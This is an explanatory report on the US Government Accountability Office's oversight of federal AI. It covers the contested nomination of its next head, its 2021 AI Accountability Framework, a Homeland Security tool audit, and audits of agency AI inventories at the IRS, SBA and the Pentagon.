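# The US Government Accountability Office and Its Oversight of AI

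## What GAO is and who leads its work on AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates the US federal government on behalf of Congress. It belongs to the legislative branch and does not answer to the president. It has about 3,000 employees, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. Since 2019, GAO has built up a team of scientists, engineers and data specialists that regularly works on AI. GAO has written a guide to managing AI systems, audited what agencies do with AI, explained generative AI to members of Congress and, in 2026, covertly tested commercial chatbots. As of early December 2026, GAO has no permanent head, and the White House and many in Congress disagree about who should get the job.

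### What GAO can and cannot do

GAO does most of its work because a congressional committee or subcommittee asks for it, or because a law or committee report requires it, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. The Comptroller General can also start work on the office's own authority. GAO presents its findings in reports and testimony, and its lawyers issue legal decisions, for instance in disputes over government contracts.

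An audit that finds a problem usually ends in recommendations, which are actions GAO asks an agency to take. The agency can refuse, or agree and then do nothing. GAO can then keep the recommendation on its public list as open and tell Congress, which it relies on to give its reports force. In December 2026, Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees GAO, complained that waste and fraud "got worse" under the last Comptroller General. He blamed Congress for failing to "take any of the recommendations and do anything with them", as Bracken (2026) reported in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

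The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's ability to withhold funds that Congress has appropriated, and it allows GAO to sue for the release of funds withheld illegally. As of December 2025, GAO had not sued over any of the second Trump administration's funding freezes, though it had found some of them illegal, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). The power to sue over withheld funds does not let GAO control how agencies use AI, but it explains much of the fight over who should lead GAO.

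GAO's work on AI takes two main forms, audits and technology assessments. An audit examines an agency's programme and makes recommendations to which that agency must respond. A technology assessment examines how a technology works, how mature it is and how it might affect people. It ends with policy options for policymakers in general, and no particular agency has to respond to them. For example, GAO's assessment of AI for forecasting storms, floods and wildfires offered five options, including closing the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas.

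GAO also often begins technology assessments on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees may want, as it did with fusion energy in 2023. The Comptroller General therefore probably has more say over which technologies GAO assesses than over what it audits, since requests and legal mandates fill so much of the audit schedule.

### How GAO came to have a technology team

Congress once got this kind of advice from a separate agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which pioneered the technology assessment as a type of report. The office closed in 1995 after Congress cut off its funding for the following fiscal year. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008. In January 2019 it set up Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), the team that now does most of its technical work on AI. GAO's *Science and Technology*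 (2025), an update for Congress published that March, recounts this history and argues that the expansion has worked.

The measure GAO uses comes from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body that Congress chartered to advise on how government runs. In October 2019 the Academy looked at six kinds of scientific and technical support that Congress needs and found gaps in four:

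- short-to-medium-term reports;
- consultation with members and their staff;
- networking, meaning contact with outside experts;
- horizon scanning, meaning early notice of technologies that may matter later.

The Academy considered whether Congress should strengthen its existing bodies, create a new agency, or strengthen its existing bodies and add an advisory office. It recommended the third option and suggested that GAO develop STAA further.

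By March 2025, GAO believed it had "substantially closed the gaps". STAA had grown from 49 staff in 2019 to a projected 175, including 42 people with PhDs. GAO cited 53 short reports called Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explainers that take about three months each. Its consultation work included more than 90 quick-turnaround jobs in 2024, some finished within 24 hours, and a new scheme in which senior officials act as "ambassadors" to members of Congress who lead no committee or subcommittee. For networking, it had the Polaris Council, a group of outside experts who advise STAA. STAA had also published 32 technology assessments since 2019, with seven or nine more under way (the update gives both figures).

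GAO was assessing its own work, at the request of the congressional appropriators who fund it. The figures count output, so they show that far more advice is available than in 2019, but not whether members of Congress used it or legislated any better because of it. The evidence is good for short reports, with 53 Spotlights published. It is thin for horizon scanning, where GAO issued the first paper in its "On the Horizon" series only in November 2024, five years after the Academy's report. GAO lists that paper's topics as gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The Academy also recommended an advisory office, so a bigger STAA meets only half of its recommendation.

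Outside critics have criticized GAO as a whole more than STAA. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained in *Congress should prioritize the comptroller general nomination and reform GAO* of a declining return on the money Congress spends on the agency. It noted that GAO had estimated possible savings of $106 billion to $208 billion without a detailed list of the recommendations that would produce them. Congress had also ordered a pilot project in 2024 to attach timeframes to new recommendations, and the think tank objected that GAO expected to begin it only in 2026. These criticisms don't address the quality of STAA's advice, but the one about timeframes matters for the AI audits because a recommendation without a date is easy to leave open.

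GAO's budget has also been disputed. GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal 2025, and its head at the time requested $933 million for 2026, MeriTalk reported. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would cut GAO's funding nearly in half, to $415.4 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 26*. In July, Senate appropriators proposed $812 million, which would have kept funding about level. The House bill would also have banned GAO from enforcing the Impoundment Control Act. The committee voted on an amendment to strike that ban, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes*.

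### The people behind the AI work

Gene Dodaro led GAO during almost all of the AI work described in this report. He spent 52 years at the agency, became its acting head in 2008 and Comptroller General in 2010, and left when his 15-year term ended on 29 December 2025. In September 2020 he convened the forum of AI experts that led to GAO's AI Accountability Framework, published in June 2021.

Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, and Taka Ariga, its chief data scientist, signed the framework. Ariga also directed the Innovation Lab, a small group (15 people by 2025) that builds data-science tools and tries out uses of AI inside GAO. On 16 May 2023, Ariga testified for GAO before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the government "cannot afford to be reactive" about AI and faced a severe shortage of people with digital skills (Ariga 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).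 Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee, and Rand Paul was its senior Republican. By 2026 Paul was chairman and Peters was the senior Democrat, and they led opposite sides of the argument over GAO's next head.

Sterling Thomas has been GAO's chief scientist since May 2024, a job that includes overseeing STAA's programmes. Thomas, a research scientist, came from Noblis, a non-profit research corporation, and had led work there for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies' research arm (Cooper, 2024, *Sterling Thomas Appointed GAO Chief Scientist*). John Neumann is STAA's managing director and held that post when GAO issued its March 2025 update.

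It is less clear who succeeded Ariga. The organisation chart that GAO (2026) issued in June lists neither Ariga nor Persons, and nobody on it has the title of chief data scientist. Lindsey Saul has the closest title, chief data and analytics officer, but that may well be a different job. Andrew Kurtzman, whom the chart lists as a director, seems to have taken over Ariga's other post as head of the Innovation Lab.

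Below these senior managers, directors run the individual audits. Two directors, Candice Wright and Kevin Walsh, are named repeatedly in the work on AI, and Walsh was also responsible for the covert test of chatbots. STAA shares the work on AI with a separate information technology team, which GAO has had for more than 40 years. That team is now called Information Technology and Cybersecurity and is led by Nick Marinos, and GAO has added staff there too.

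### The contest over the next Comptroller General

If there is no Senate-confirmed deputy, a departing Comptroller General chooses an acting successor from inside the agency. The Senate has not confirmed a deputy since the Nixon administration, so Dodaro made the choice, and Orice Williams Brown became acting Comptroller General on 30 December 2025. Brown had worked at GAO for more than three decades, running its financial markets team from 2011 to 2017, then heading its relations with Congress, and serving as chief operating officer from 2021. An acting Comptroller General has all the powers of the office until the Senate confirms someone.

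When the office of comptroller general, GAO's head, becomes vacant, a 1980 law sets up a commission of ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the Senate's president pro tempore, both parties' leaders in each chamber, and the senior member of each party on each of the two committees that oversee GAO. The commission must recommend at least three people. The president then nominates someone, whom the Senate must confirm. GAO says the president "typically" picks from the commission's list, which suggests that the president may choose someone else.

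The procedure has never run very smoothly. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reviews the three times Congress has used it. In 1981 the commission sent eight names to Ronald Reagan, who chose one. In the 1990s its members could not agree, so each party sent Bill Clinton its own list. Clinton had a third list of his own, and he nominated David Walker, who was on all three. After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission interviewed some 20 candidates over two years, but it split again and sent two lists. Dodaro was chosen through that process.

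The commission never met in 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections in early November, so Republicans would lose control of the Senate in January. On Wednesday 11 November, according to Democratic aides, Paul's staff asked some Democratic offices for suggestions and gave them until eight the next morning. On Thursday Paul announced a hearing for "a nominee to be Comptroller General", without naming the nominee. President Trump nominated Eric Ueland on Monday 16 November.

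Ueland is deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and issues rules to agencies, including rules on AI. Ueland, whose background is in legislative procedure, spent years as a senior Republican aide in the Senate, then held posts at the White House and the State Department in the first Trump administration. The nomination would put a top OMB official in charge of GAO, which has clashed with OMB since Trump's first term. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) called the situation unprecedented.

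Most of that dispute is about impoundment. GAO found that Trump's 2019 hold on military aid to Ukraine broke the 1974 law. It has also objected repeatedly to the "pocket rescission", in which the president proposes to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they lapse while the proposal is before Congress. Trump did this with nearly $5 billion in 2025. In September 2026, GAO declared another cancellation, of $810 million, illegal.

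Russell Vought, the director of OMB and Ueland's superior, wrote in response that GAO "has become hyper partisan" and that its legal findings depend on whether a Democrat is in the White House. The administration also argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive. Vought has even said that GAO "shouldn't exist". Dodaro answered that Vought "does not value transparency and accountability" and credited GAO with saving taxpayers over $1.2 trillion during Dodaro's tenure, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*.

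The charge of partisanship is hard to judge from the impoundment cases. GAO has been consistent on pocket rescissions, which it called illegal in 2018, before Trump had carried one out, and again in 2025. But Trump was president both times, so this consistency doesn't show how GAO treats Democrats, which is what Vought's claim is about.

Because an ordinary audit only makes recommendations, the argument about GAO's authority matters mainly when GAO needs something from the executive branch. Without the relevant documents, for example, it can audit very little about an AI system. Peters said at Ueland's hearing on 19 November that OMB was refusing to cooperate with GAO audits, and Bracken (2026), in *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, described non-cooperation as common across the Trump administration.

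At the same hearing, Ueland promised to "call it as I see it" and denied being "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". Ueland said that experience at OMB would be an asset to GAO, and that the only conversation with Vought about the job was to tell Vought that Ueland wanted it. Asked to grade GAO, Ueland gave it a "medium", citing the 30 items still open on its list of high-risk government programmes.

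The opponents' first objection is a conflict of interest. Ueland would have to rule on whether OMB, including OMB under Ueland, had broken the impoundment law, and decide whether to take OMB to court. Peters said that Ueland, when asked about enforcing that law, "just parroted the president's opposition" to it. Keeping every promise made at the hearing would not remove the conflict, which would also affect the work on AI because GAO audits how agencies carry out the AI rules that OMB writes.

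In an open letter on 30 November, 540 former GAO employees made a different argument. They wrote that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", however rigorous the staff's work. This seems the most serious objection, and it does not depend on Ueland's character. GAO can only make recommendations, so it needs credibility with both parties.

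The procedure was also disputed. Dodaro and Walker, the two most recent Comptrollers General, wrote in *Fortune* that the law requires the commission to draw up a list. Paul replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that last time each party had sent in its own names. He is right about the two lists, but they came after a long round of applications and interviews. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not "completely sure" about the spirit. His reading fits GAO's use of the word "typically", since the commission must recommend candidates but it is less clear that the president must wait for them. Republicans held six of the commission's ten seats, so the regular process was unlikely to have shut them out.

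The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Senate leaders had hoped to confirm Ueland in a single vote on a package of nominees, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, will not allow it. In remarks quoted by Boggioni in *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee*, Tillis doubted that Ueland could "withstand the pressure" from the people behind the nomination. By 2 December, Tillis was insisting that the problem was the selection process, not Ueland, according to the HuffPost report quoted in Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). John Curtis of Utah, another Republican with early doubts, changed his mind after Ueland gave assurances about GAO's independence.

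On 4 December Tillis again refused to let the nomination through quickly and called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). Republican leaders had by then dropped Ueland from the package. They can still hold a separate vote, but it would use some of the little floor time they have left in December. If they do not, the matter passes to the next Senate, where Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has committed the new majority to a "bipartisan process", according to Heckman's *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a nominee whom both parties can support. Brown remains in charge until the vacancy is filled, which took more than two years on each of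 the last two occasions.

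## The 2021 AI Accountability Framework

The AI Accountability Framework is GAO's guide to managing and auditing AI systems. GAO wrote it mainly for federal agencies and their auditors, but companies and state governments can also use it.

### The problem of evidence

Auditors need evidence for their findings, and that evidence can be hard to get from an AI system. GAO called such a system a "black box" because the software may be too complex for anyone to follow how it reaches an answer, or the company that sold it may keep its workings secret. Experts GAO consulted thought that most AI systems would be hard to analyze directly even if an auditor had the software, the data and the trained model.

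Secrecy is easier to fix than complexity, because an agency can require access in its contracts. Canada's government, for example, keeps the right to inspect and test automated decision systems, including vendors' proprietary components, when an audit requires it. At the framework's launch, Ariga warned that letting vendors shield their intellectual property from auditors would do long-term harm, according to FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*.

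Federal agencies already had principles for AI by 2021. The Department of Defense had five, and an executive order of December 2020 set out nine for the rest of the government. But an auditor also needs to know which documents or test results would show that a system is, for example, "equitable". GAO wrote the framework to identify that kind of evidence.

### How GAO wrote it

GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021. At the forum on 9 and 10 September 2020, 23 experts from 20 organisations discussed what an auditor of AI should look for. GAO also reviewed 68 publications and held 34 interviews, including with federal officials, developers, lawyers and civil liberties advocates. A practice counted as a "key practice" if at least two independent sources described it as important.

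GAO then sent a draft to the forum's participants for comment. GAO calls this "independent validation", but the outside reviewers had helped to supply the framework's content, and the only other reviewers were GAO's own specialists. Agreement between two sources also does not show that systems managed in this way make fewer mistakes. GAO did not test whether they do, and in 2021 there was probably little evidence to test it with.

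### Four principles and 31 practices

GAO grouped the practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring.

The framework lists nine governance practices, six for the organisation and three for each system. An agency should set goals for its AI that are specific enough to measure. It should also have a risk plan just for AI that separates the system's risks from those of the underlying business, such as the financial crime a bank faces whether or not it uses AI. Under the transparency practice, the agency tells outsiders what the system is and isn't for, how it works and where it falls short.

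The eight data practices cover both the data developers use to build a model and the data the system takes in once it is running. An agency should record where its data came from and check that they are accurate, complete and representative of the people the system will serve. It should also examine the variables in the model. GAO illustrates why in its background chapter with a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that selected patients for extra care. The developers had used health care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores, even though it had no data on race.

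Performance also has nine practices, three of which appear twice, once for a system's components and once for the whole system. The agency should choose measures that others can reproduce. It should test accuracy separately for each demographic group, because a good overall figure can hide a high error rate in one group. It also has to decide how closely people will supervise the system. With a person "in the loop", the AI only advises and the person decides. With a person "on the loop", the person watches the system and can take over. With people "out of the loop", nobody can override the system. GAO suggests closer supervision where a mistake could affect someone's civil rights.

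The framework includes five monitoring practices because a system that worked at launch may stop working later. How often an agency should check a system depends on its use. Phishing detection needs more frequent checks than image recognition software, since criminals change their tactics and the appearance of most objects changes little. The agency should also periodically ask whether it still needs the system. One forum participant said that a model trained on 2019 traffic might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced traffic. Before expanding a system, the agency should determine where else it is likely to work, since a model built around one hospital's patients may do badly at another.

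### How an auditor uses a practice

Each practice comes with questions and audit procedures. Under these procedures, auditors collect and review certain records, then interview certain people.

Practice 4.2, for example, is about drift, which GAO divides into two kinds. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of a system's input data from those of its training data. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the system's predictions. An agency should decide in advance what range of drift it will accept and retrain the system if drift goes beyond that range.

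The auditor asks whether the agency has set an acceptable range of drift, whether it based that range on a risk assessment, and how it would detect drift. The auditor collects the monitoring plans and any other documents that give the range and explain its basis, and reviews them along with the agency's statistical tests. The auditor also interviews developers, engineers, data scientists and programme managers about whether the range is appropriate.

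Suppose an agency uses a classifier to sort benefit claims into those it can pay at once and those that need a closer look. The classifier is right 94% of the time at launch, and the agency's monitoring plan allows accuracy to fall by three percentage points, to 91%. A fall in accuracy is a common symptom of drift, though accuracy is not a measure of drift. A year later, staff check a random sample of 1,000 claims by hand and find that the classifier got 88% of them right.

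With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 90%. Bad luck in the sampling is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the agency handles 10,000 claims a month, it can expect about 1,200 errors, compared with the 900 it was prepared to accept.

The auditor would conclude that the system is outside its range and check how the agency responded. If staff recorded the result and retrained the model, the monitoring worked. If they filed the result and did nothing more, the auditor has a finding and would probably recommend that the agency correct the system and document the correction.

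The auditor would also ask why the agency chose three points. If a developer just picked a round number, the agency has no risk assessment behind its range and has only partly met the practice. The auditor can't use the framework to rule that 91% was too low for decisions about people's benefits. GAO deliberately set no acceptable level of performance, because the right level depends on the use.

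### The Homeland Security audit

In February 2024, GAO published an audit that applied the framework to a system at the Department of Homeland Security. GAO first looked for AI that the department used in cybersecurity. The department's AI use case inventory, the public list of AI uses that each agency must compile, had 21 entries for 2022, two of them about cybersecurity.

In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, the people who ran one of the two tools told GAO that it was not AI. The office that compiled the inventory said the tool met the government's broad legal definition of AI, but acknowledged that it did not check whether entries were AI. The tool was still in the public inventory that November.

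That left one system to audit, a tool called Automated PII (personally identifiable information) Detection. It belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the department that shares information about cyber threats with companies and other governments. The tool scans incoming threat reports for personal details such as names and email addresses, and flags them so an analyst can remove any unrelated to the threat.

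GAO chose 11 of the 31 practices as suitable for the tool and for an early stage of AI adoption. It rated each one by how many of the relevant questions CISA could answer with evidence. CISA fully met four practices, partly met five and did not meet two.

| GAO's rating | Number | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 4 | Stakeholder involvement; technical specifications; legal compliance; human supervision |
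| Mostly implemented | 2 | Clear goals; documentation of components |
| Partially implemented | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; planning for monitoring |
| Minimally implemented | 1 | Documentation of the whole system's performance |
| Not implemented | 2 | Sources of data; reliability of data |

Both failures were about data. CISA could not document what data its developers had used to build the tool because the people involved had left and the agency kept records for only three years. Officials thought the data "may have included" made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers. They considered the data adequate but had no assessment to support that.

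Some of the partial ratings also involved gaps in measurement and testing. CISA wanted the tool to speed up the sharing of threat information but had no measure of speed. It gave GAO five test reports, but only two concerned the tool. One covered tests of the human review that follows detection, and the other covered tests that CISA ran after putting the current version into use.

A senior official objected that the department had followed its existing rules for buying technology, which didn't require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. That is a reasonable defence of the original developers, but CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022, and the department's 2020 AI strategy required continual performance checks.

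GAO made eight recommendations, one on checking the inventory and seven on the tool. The department agreed with all eight, and GAO now lists them as closed and implemented, based on steps taken between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now tracks false detections and the time from detection to sharing on a dashboard that analysts check monthly. It has also written a monitoring plan, testing procedures and a document defining responsibilities.

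This is a good result for an office that can't give orders, but at least one of the closures looks lenient. GAO had asked CISA to document the data used to *develop* the tool. GAO says the document that satisfied this recommendation explains how the tool receives threat reports from outside partners, which are the data it processes now. GAO doesn't mention anyone recovering the original development data, which may no longer have existed after the three-year limit on records.

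### Limits and influence

The framework is voluntary, but an agency that ignores it risks a poor rating if GAO audits it. In the Homeland Security audit, GAO strengthened its case by also citing executive orders, White House guidance and the department's own strategy, which are harder for officials to dismiss.

A more serious weakness is how much the audits depend on paperwork. This is only partly due to the framework, which calls for auditors to run statistics on samples of the training data (practice 2.2) and run test cases through the model (practice 3.3). GAO did neither at Homeland Security. It could not sample the data because CISA no longer had it, and the 11 practices GAO used included the two on documenting performance but none of those on assessing it. The audit therefore established that CISA kept poor records of how well the tool worked, but not how often the tool missed someone's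 personal details, which is presumably what matters to the people named in the threat reports.

The framework also predates today's generative models, which produce text, images or code on request. An agency that buys access to one usually can't find out exactly what data the vendor trained it on, so it would struggle with the same two practices that CISA failed. Accuracy is also harder to define for a tool that drafts letters than for one that sorts claims. An auditor would also want to know what an AI agent, which carries out tasks on other computer systems, has permission to do, and none of the framework's questions covers that directly. The practices on goals, responsibilities and human supervision still apply, but they would need more specific questions.

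GAO seems not to have revised the framework, although Ariga said in 2021 that it would evolve and might lead to a scorecard for agencies. On its AI page, GAO writes that oversight "needs to evolve" as agencies adopt generative AI, and points readers to the 2021 practices. In 2025, GAO recommended the same practices to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was having trouble acquiring generative AI tools.

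There is little sign that other organisations have formally adopted the framework. FedScoop reported at the launch that inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, had "expressed interest". GAO also promoted the framework to audit offices abroad in an INTOSAI Journal article, *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, which presented it as a way for non-experts to ask the right questions. Some offices may have borrowed from it without saying so.

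The better-known American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. NIST issued it in January 2023, a year and a half after GAO's framework. It is also voluntary and covers many of the same topics under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST wrote mainly for organisations that want to manage their own risks, whereas GAO added instructions for an outside auditor.

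*Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021) is an August 2021 email in which a GAO scientist pointed NIST to GAO's work while NIST was still developing its own guide. The email does not prove that GAO influenced NIST. The two guides can be used together, and GAO drew on NIST's guidance as well as its own when it audited Homeland Security.

### GAO's own use of AI

As of March 2026, GAO listed ten uses of AI in its own work, five of them in operation. In these five, AI sorts findings from audits of organisations that receive federal money, groups public comments by theme, extracts data from documents, finds new laws that require a GAO audit, and summarises a staff survey. A generative AI tool for GAO's staff was still a late-stage prototype.

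GAO's *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, commits the agency to the standards it applies to others. A person must review any AI-generated content that informs an audit, and staff must disclose that they used AI and ground the content in sources that others can verify. GAO also plans to build AI agents for its own work. An AI Council, co-led by the chief technology officer and the chief scientist, reviews proposed uses and recommends which to approve.

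The strategy has five pillars, and GAO rated its own maturity on each as foundational (the lowest level), developing or advanced. It rated governance, choice of uses, workforce and monitoring as developing, and data and infrastructure as foundational. GAO still has to inventory its internal data and write rules for recording where the data behind its AI come from. It had faulted CISA two and a half years earlier for failing to keep such records.

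GAO's candour is welcome, but "developing" seems a generous description of its monitoring. GAO has added AI to its risk register, but it has no way yet to track what each use costs and delivers, and it has not set thresholds for judging its AI projects as a group. It plans to have measures for all five pillars before it updates the strategy in 2027.

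## Audits of how federal agencies use AI

In the Homeland Security audit, GAO studied a single tool in detail. In most of its other audits of government AI, it looks more broadly at whether an agency knows what AI it has and follows the rules for managing it.

These audits usually start from the AI use case inventory. A use case is a particular job for AI, such as spotting activity at the border in camera and radar data. A December 2020 executive order required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the inventory a legal requirement.

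### The 2023 baseline

In December 2023, GAO published an audit of 23 large civilian agencies. GAO compared their AI inventories with the official instructions, and their other work on AI with the requirements in executive orders, OMB guidance and federal law. GAO left out the Department of Defense because it had recently covered the department in separate reports.

Twenty of the 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal 2022, and the other three reported none. Only about 200 of those uses were current.

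Five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Some did not include each project's stage, so readers could not tell working systems from ideas. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, 15 of them about fixing inventories. Its public list shows 31 of the 35 as open, including all 15 on inventories. But the newest note on that list dates from August 2024, and agencies have compiled two more rounds of inventories since then, so the number still to be carried out may well be lower.

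Agencies with recommendations still labeled "open" have also responded in very different ways. The Department of Transportation sent GAO a new inventory but had followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. The Department of Labor had not sent GAO an update. The Department of Veterans Affairs sent an inventory that lacked required information, and in September 2025 GAO testified that the department still had not carried out the recommendation.

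### Two recommendations to OMB

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to give agencies guidance on acquiring and using AI. GAO found in 2023 that OMB had not done so, and recommended that it issue guidance with everything the law required, including a template for the plans that agencies had to write. OMB agreed, and in March 2024 it issued a memorandum on managing AI. By May, GAO considered most of the requirement met, but it kept the recommendation open because OMB had not supplied the template.

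OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025, according to a July 2025 GAO report on generative AI, but GAO's note on the recommendation still describes the position in May 2024. GAO's remaining complaint was about a template, though a reader who saw only the word "open" would probably think that OMB had ignored the law.

GAO also asked OMB to publish a roadmap of the AI guidance it planned to issue, with timelines. OMB objected that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, had just made this unnecessary. The order gave OMB a list of tasks with deadlines. In July 2024 GAO decided that the order fully met its recommendation, which it marked "Closed – Implemented".

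President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but GAO lists the recommendation as closed. GAO closes a recommendation when it is satisfied with the remedy, and does not necessarily reopen it if the remedy later disappears. The practical loss was probably small, because OMB had already issued its main guidance and another order Trump signed that month led to replacements by April. Until then, though, agencies were working under guidance that OMB was about to rewrite, and a public roadmap is supposed to help with that kind of uncertainty.

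### Counting the uses

In a July 2025 report, GAO measured how fast federal agencies were adopting AI. It checked the AI inventories that 11 agencies had submitted to OMB for duplicate and missing entries, and asked the agencies which uses involved generative AI. From 2023 to 2024, total uses rose from 571 to 1,110, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

Many of those 282 were not yet working systems. Agencies had only stated a need for 84 of them and were still buying or developing another 75. About 61% of the 282 were for internal support, such as improving written communications or summarising reports. The Department of Energy and NASA both reported fewer uses of AI in 2024, which their officials attributed to clearer instructions on what counted as research and development.

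Fifty-six federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive calculated a 105% increase from 2024, while FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70%, because the two outlets used different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, whereas PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which produces a 69% increase. The lower rate is probably better because it seems to be based on a fuller count.

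The 2025 total is a count of list entries, about 9% of which were for uses that agencies had already retired. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to report ordinary commercial AI products in consolidated form because listing each one had become impractical. An assistant that thousands of employees use every day may therefore add less to the total than a few small pilots.

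Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out further weaknesses. Agencies report on themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include. Some uses have no permanent identifier, which makes them hard to track from year to year.

### The tax service, AI purchasing and small business

GAO looked more closely at particular agencies and problems in 2026. Four audits published between March and October made 15 recommendations. The agencies agreed with all 15, and GAO lists them all as open, though the oldest date only from March.

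The March audit examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO compared the agency's internal and public AI inventories with the rules and interviewed IRS and Treasury officials. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Of these, 77 were still in development. The IRS left 65 out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were research.

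The IRS cut its staff heavily in 2025. Officials in its research and statistics group told GAO that they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time. The agency still planned to use more AI, but it had not worked out what skills it would need or how to get them.

More than a quarter of the inventory entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency. GAO also learned of several AI tools, bought to help build criminal cases, that were not in the inventory. Their omission seems the most serious finding. The IRS may have good reason to keep such tools off a public list, but if they are missing from the internal list too, the office that governs AI at the agency may not know to check them.

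GAO made eight recommendations to the IRS, including writing a plan for its AI workforce, checking the quality of inventory entries and searching its existing contracts for AI. The IRS was due to report on its progress in fall 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which supports purchasing across the government. Officials said they struggled to find technical experts to evaluate bids and found the costs of AI hard to understand.

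The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of the maps and other geographic results from a model with its federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

OMB wants agencies to share such lessons through an online repository that GSA developed. GAO found that none of the four agencies, including GSA, required its officials to collect lessons systematically. It recommended that all four start collecting lessons and submit them to the repository, including contract clauses that had worked well. GAO had chosen the four partly for the maturity of their AI purchasing, so less experienced agencies could well be doing worse.

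The Small Business Administration (SBA), which helps small firms get loans and government contracts, published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May, drew on an expert panel to discuss possible uses of AI and checked the agency's records against the reporting rules.

The agency adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but officials said they had thought the agency had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. They had missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

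In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to release an inventory by December. It never released one. When GAO asked why, nobody at the agency could explain, because the responsible staff had left without documenting their decisions.

The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them, then began seven small pilot projects. Its first public inventory, issued on 12 March 2026, consisted of those seven projects. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that the agency had missed the late January deadline.

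GAO's one recommendation was that the agency write down who must produce the inventory and how. A House bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would make this a legal requirement.

### The Department of Defense

The Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. Its officials told GAO that the department had 378 as of February 2026 and that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). One of them is Maven, a system that identifies objects in images and video and helps military commands locate them.

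GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 examined how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set out 64 lines of work in 2022 to put them into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees this work, but the military services and other parts of the department do much of it.

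As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A 2023 memo had authorised ten positions in the Responsible AI office, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three as of February 2026, a figure Oliverio also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

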